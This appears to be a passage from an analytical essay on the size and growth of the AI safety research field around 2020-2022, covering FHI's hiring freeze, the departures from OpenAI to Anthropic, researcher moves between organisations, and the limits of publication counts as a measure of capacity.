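By late 2021 FHI could not grow, because it was under a hiring freeze and Oxford University had barred it from raising funds. It had enough money to last until the following year, when it expected fundraising to resume, so a shortage of donors was not the cause. In earlier years, too, difficulty finding suitable people seems to have limited FHI more than money did.

Some of FHI's apparent decline came from GovAI's departure in 2021. GovAI left partly to be more independent of the university and partly so that Allan Dafoe could take a job at DeepMind. It had nine core researchers in 2020, and at the end of 2021 it held about $3.5 million, enough for two to three years. The move would appear as a loss in a count of FHI alone and as a gain of about the same size in a count of new organisations, but it did not itself change the size of the field.

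A hiring freeze reduces capacity less visibly, because researchers at university institutes often have short contracts and those who leave cannot be replaced. FHI published no staff counts over time that would show how many posts went unfilled. Leech's impression that FHI declined between 2020 and 2022 is consistent with the freeze, though part of the decline he saw must have been GovAI's departure.

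AI Impacts had a similar problem but was much smaller, so a single departure could remove a third or more of its staff. Its researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, and for most of 2021 AI Impacts had only one or two people.

### The departures from OpenAI

In December 2020 most of OpenAI's safety team left. Hogarth and Benaich name eight people who went from OpenAI to found or join Anthropic. It is hard to say what the field gained from these moves, because not all of the eight had worked mainly on safety. Chris Olah had led research on the inner workings of neural networks, Tom Henighan had been on the technical safety team and Daniela Amodei had been vice-president for safety. But Tom Brown had built the systems that made it possible to train much larger models, Ben Mann had developed a prototype of OpenAI's commercial interface and Jack Clark had been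 policy director. Dario Amodei, the most senior of the group, had pioneered OpenAI's large language models.

When Olah or Henighan changed employer, the number of safety researchers stayed the same. Brown is harder to classify. Anthropic called itself a safety company, so counting its whole staff would add Brown to the safety total, even if he went on building systems to train large models. The company's description of itself is not enough to establish whether his new job was safety work.

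Anthropic also raised $124 million from investors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. This is more than the grant databases record for the whole field in 2021, but the money was an investment in a company that would train expensive models, and little of it can have paid for safety researchers' salaries that year.

Other well-known researchers also moved within the field:

| Researcher | Left | Joined or founded |
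|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Australian National University | DeepMind |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI | DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Buck Shlegeris | MIRI | Redwood Research |

These moves did not immediately change the number of people in the field. Their later effect depends on whether the old employer hired a replacement and whether the new one hired more people around the newcomer. OpenAI had rebuilt its alignment team by August 2022. Redwood's staff of ten included Shlegeris and, unless the others all came from other safety groups, some people new to the field. The new organisations of 2021 thus started largely with people who already worked in the field, which grew later as they and OpenAI recruited.

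### Publications compared with staff

The number of papers depends heavily on who is counting, which limits its value as a measure of capacity, even though papers, unlike budgets, are a product of research. The analysis that McAleese cited includes fewer than 20 preprints and forum posts for 2017, but about 95 papers that year addressed the problems set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Many of those papers dealt with the reliability of ordinary machine-learning systems, and their authors might well have written them without any concern about catastrophe.

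Counting publications by organisation avoids some of these problems. One reviewer wrote an annual guide to the field for donors, and the figures below show how many of the works discussed in it were led by researchers at each of three main groups. The counts include books and substantial blog posts, and each year runs roughly from December to November.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
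| MIRI | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CHAI | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| FHI, including GovAI | 9 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| Total | 23 | 16 | 36 | 33 |

At MIRI and CHAI, the two groups with both publication counts and budget figures, the number of works counted rose by 14% between 2018 and 2021, while spending rose by 68%. But one person selected the works, and he noted that he covered only a sample of CHAI's papers. His reading time was limited, so his count would tend to stay steady however fast the field grew.

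Published output and resources often moved in opposite directions within an organisation. MIRI had five more research staff at the end of 2019 than a year earlier, but the number of its works in the guide fell from four to two. The number fell because of a policy, announced in November 2018, of keeping most results private unless MIRI saw a specific safety benefit in releasing them. MIRI later warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Most of its largest team's work, including the project that failed, would not have appeared in a count of papers.

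CHAI, by contrast, produced twice as many works in 2021 as in 2019 while spending 38% less. Doctoral students may have been finishing projects begun before the pandemic, since a paper can appear a year or more after the work it reports. The same delay occurred at the Cambridge centre, which had published very little by 2016 and noticeably more in 2018 on almost the same budget.

FHI's numbers fit the account of its freeze better. Its works fell from 23 in 2020, when GovAI was still part of it, to seven in 2021. GovAI produced another ten in 2021, which would bring the total to 17, so more than half of the apparent fall came from the split. The remaining drop of six could reflect the freeze or an unusually productive 2020.

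Weighting papers by citations does not make them a better guide to an organisation's size. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compared organisations by citations, using a database they compiled of safety papers from 2016 to 2020. FHI came far ahead on strategy and other non-technical work, and GCRI came second, although GCRI never spent more than about $300,000 a year in that period. On technical work, CHAI ranked above MIRI, which by 2020 was spending more than four times as much. MIRI did not publish openly and worked on subjects with few other authors, both of which reduce citations.

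Adding up organisations' publication lists also counts joint papers more than once. A 2020 report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can verify had authors from OpenAI, FHI, CSET and two Cambridge centres, among many others, and would appear on all five of their lists. Such collaborations seem to have been common among these groups, so a sum of their lists would overstate output. The sum would also rise if researchers collaborated more without doing any extra work.

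The conference count in *Whose Safety?*, by contrast, misses some of these groups' output. It includes 34 papers for 2020, fewer than the 36 works from just three groups in the donors' guide. Part of the count's steep later rise could therefore have come from specialists sending more of their work to conferences.
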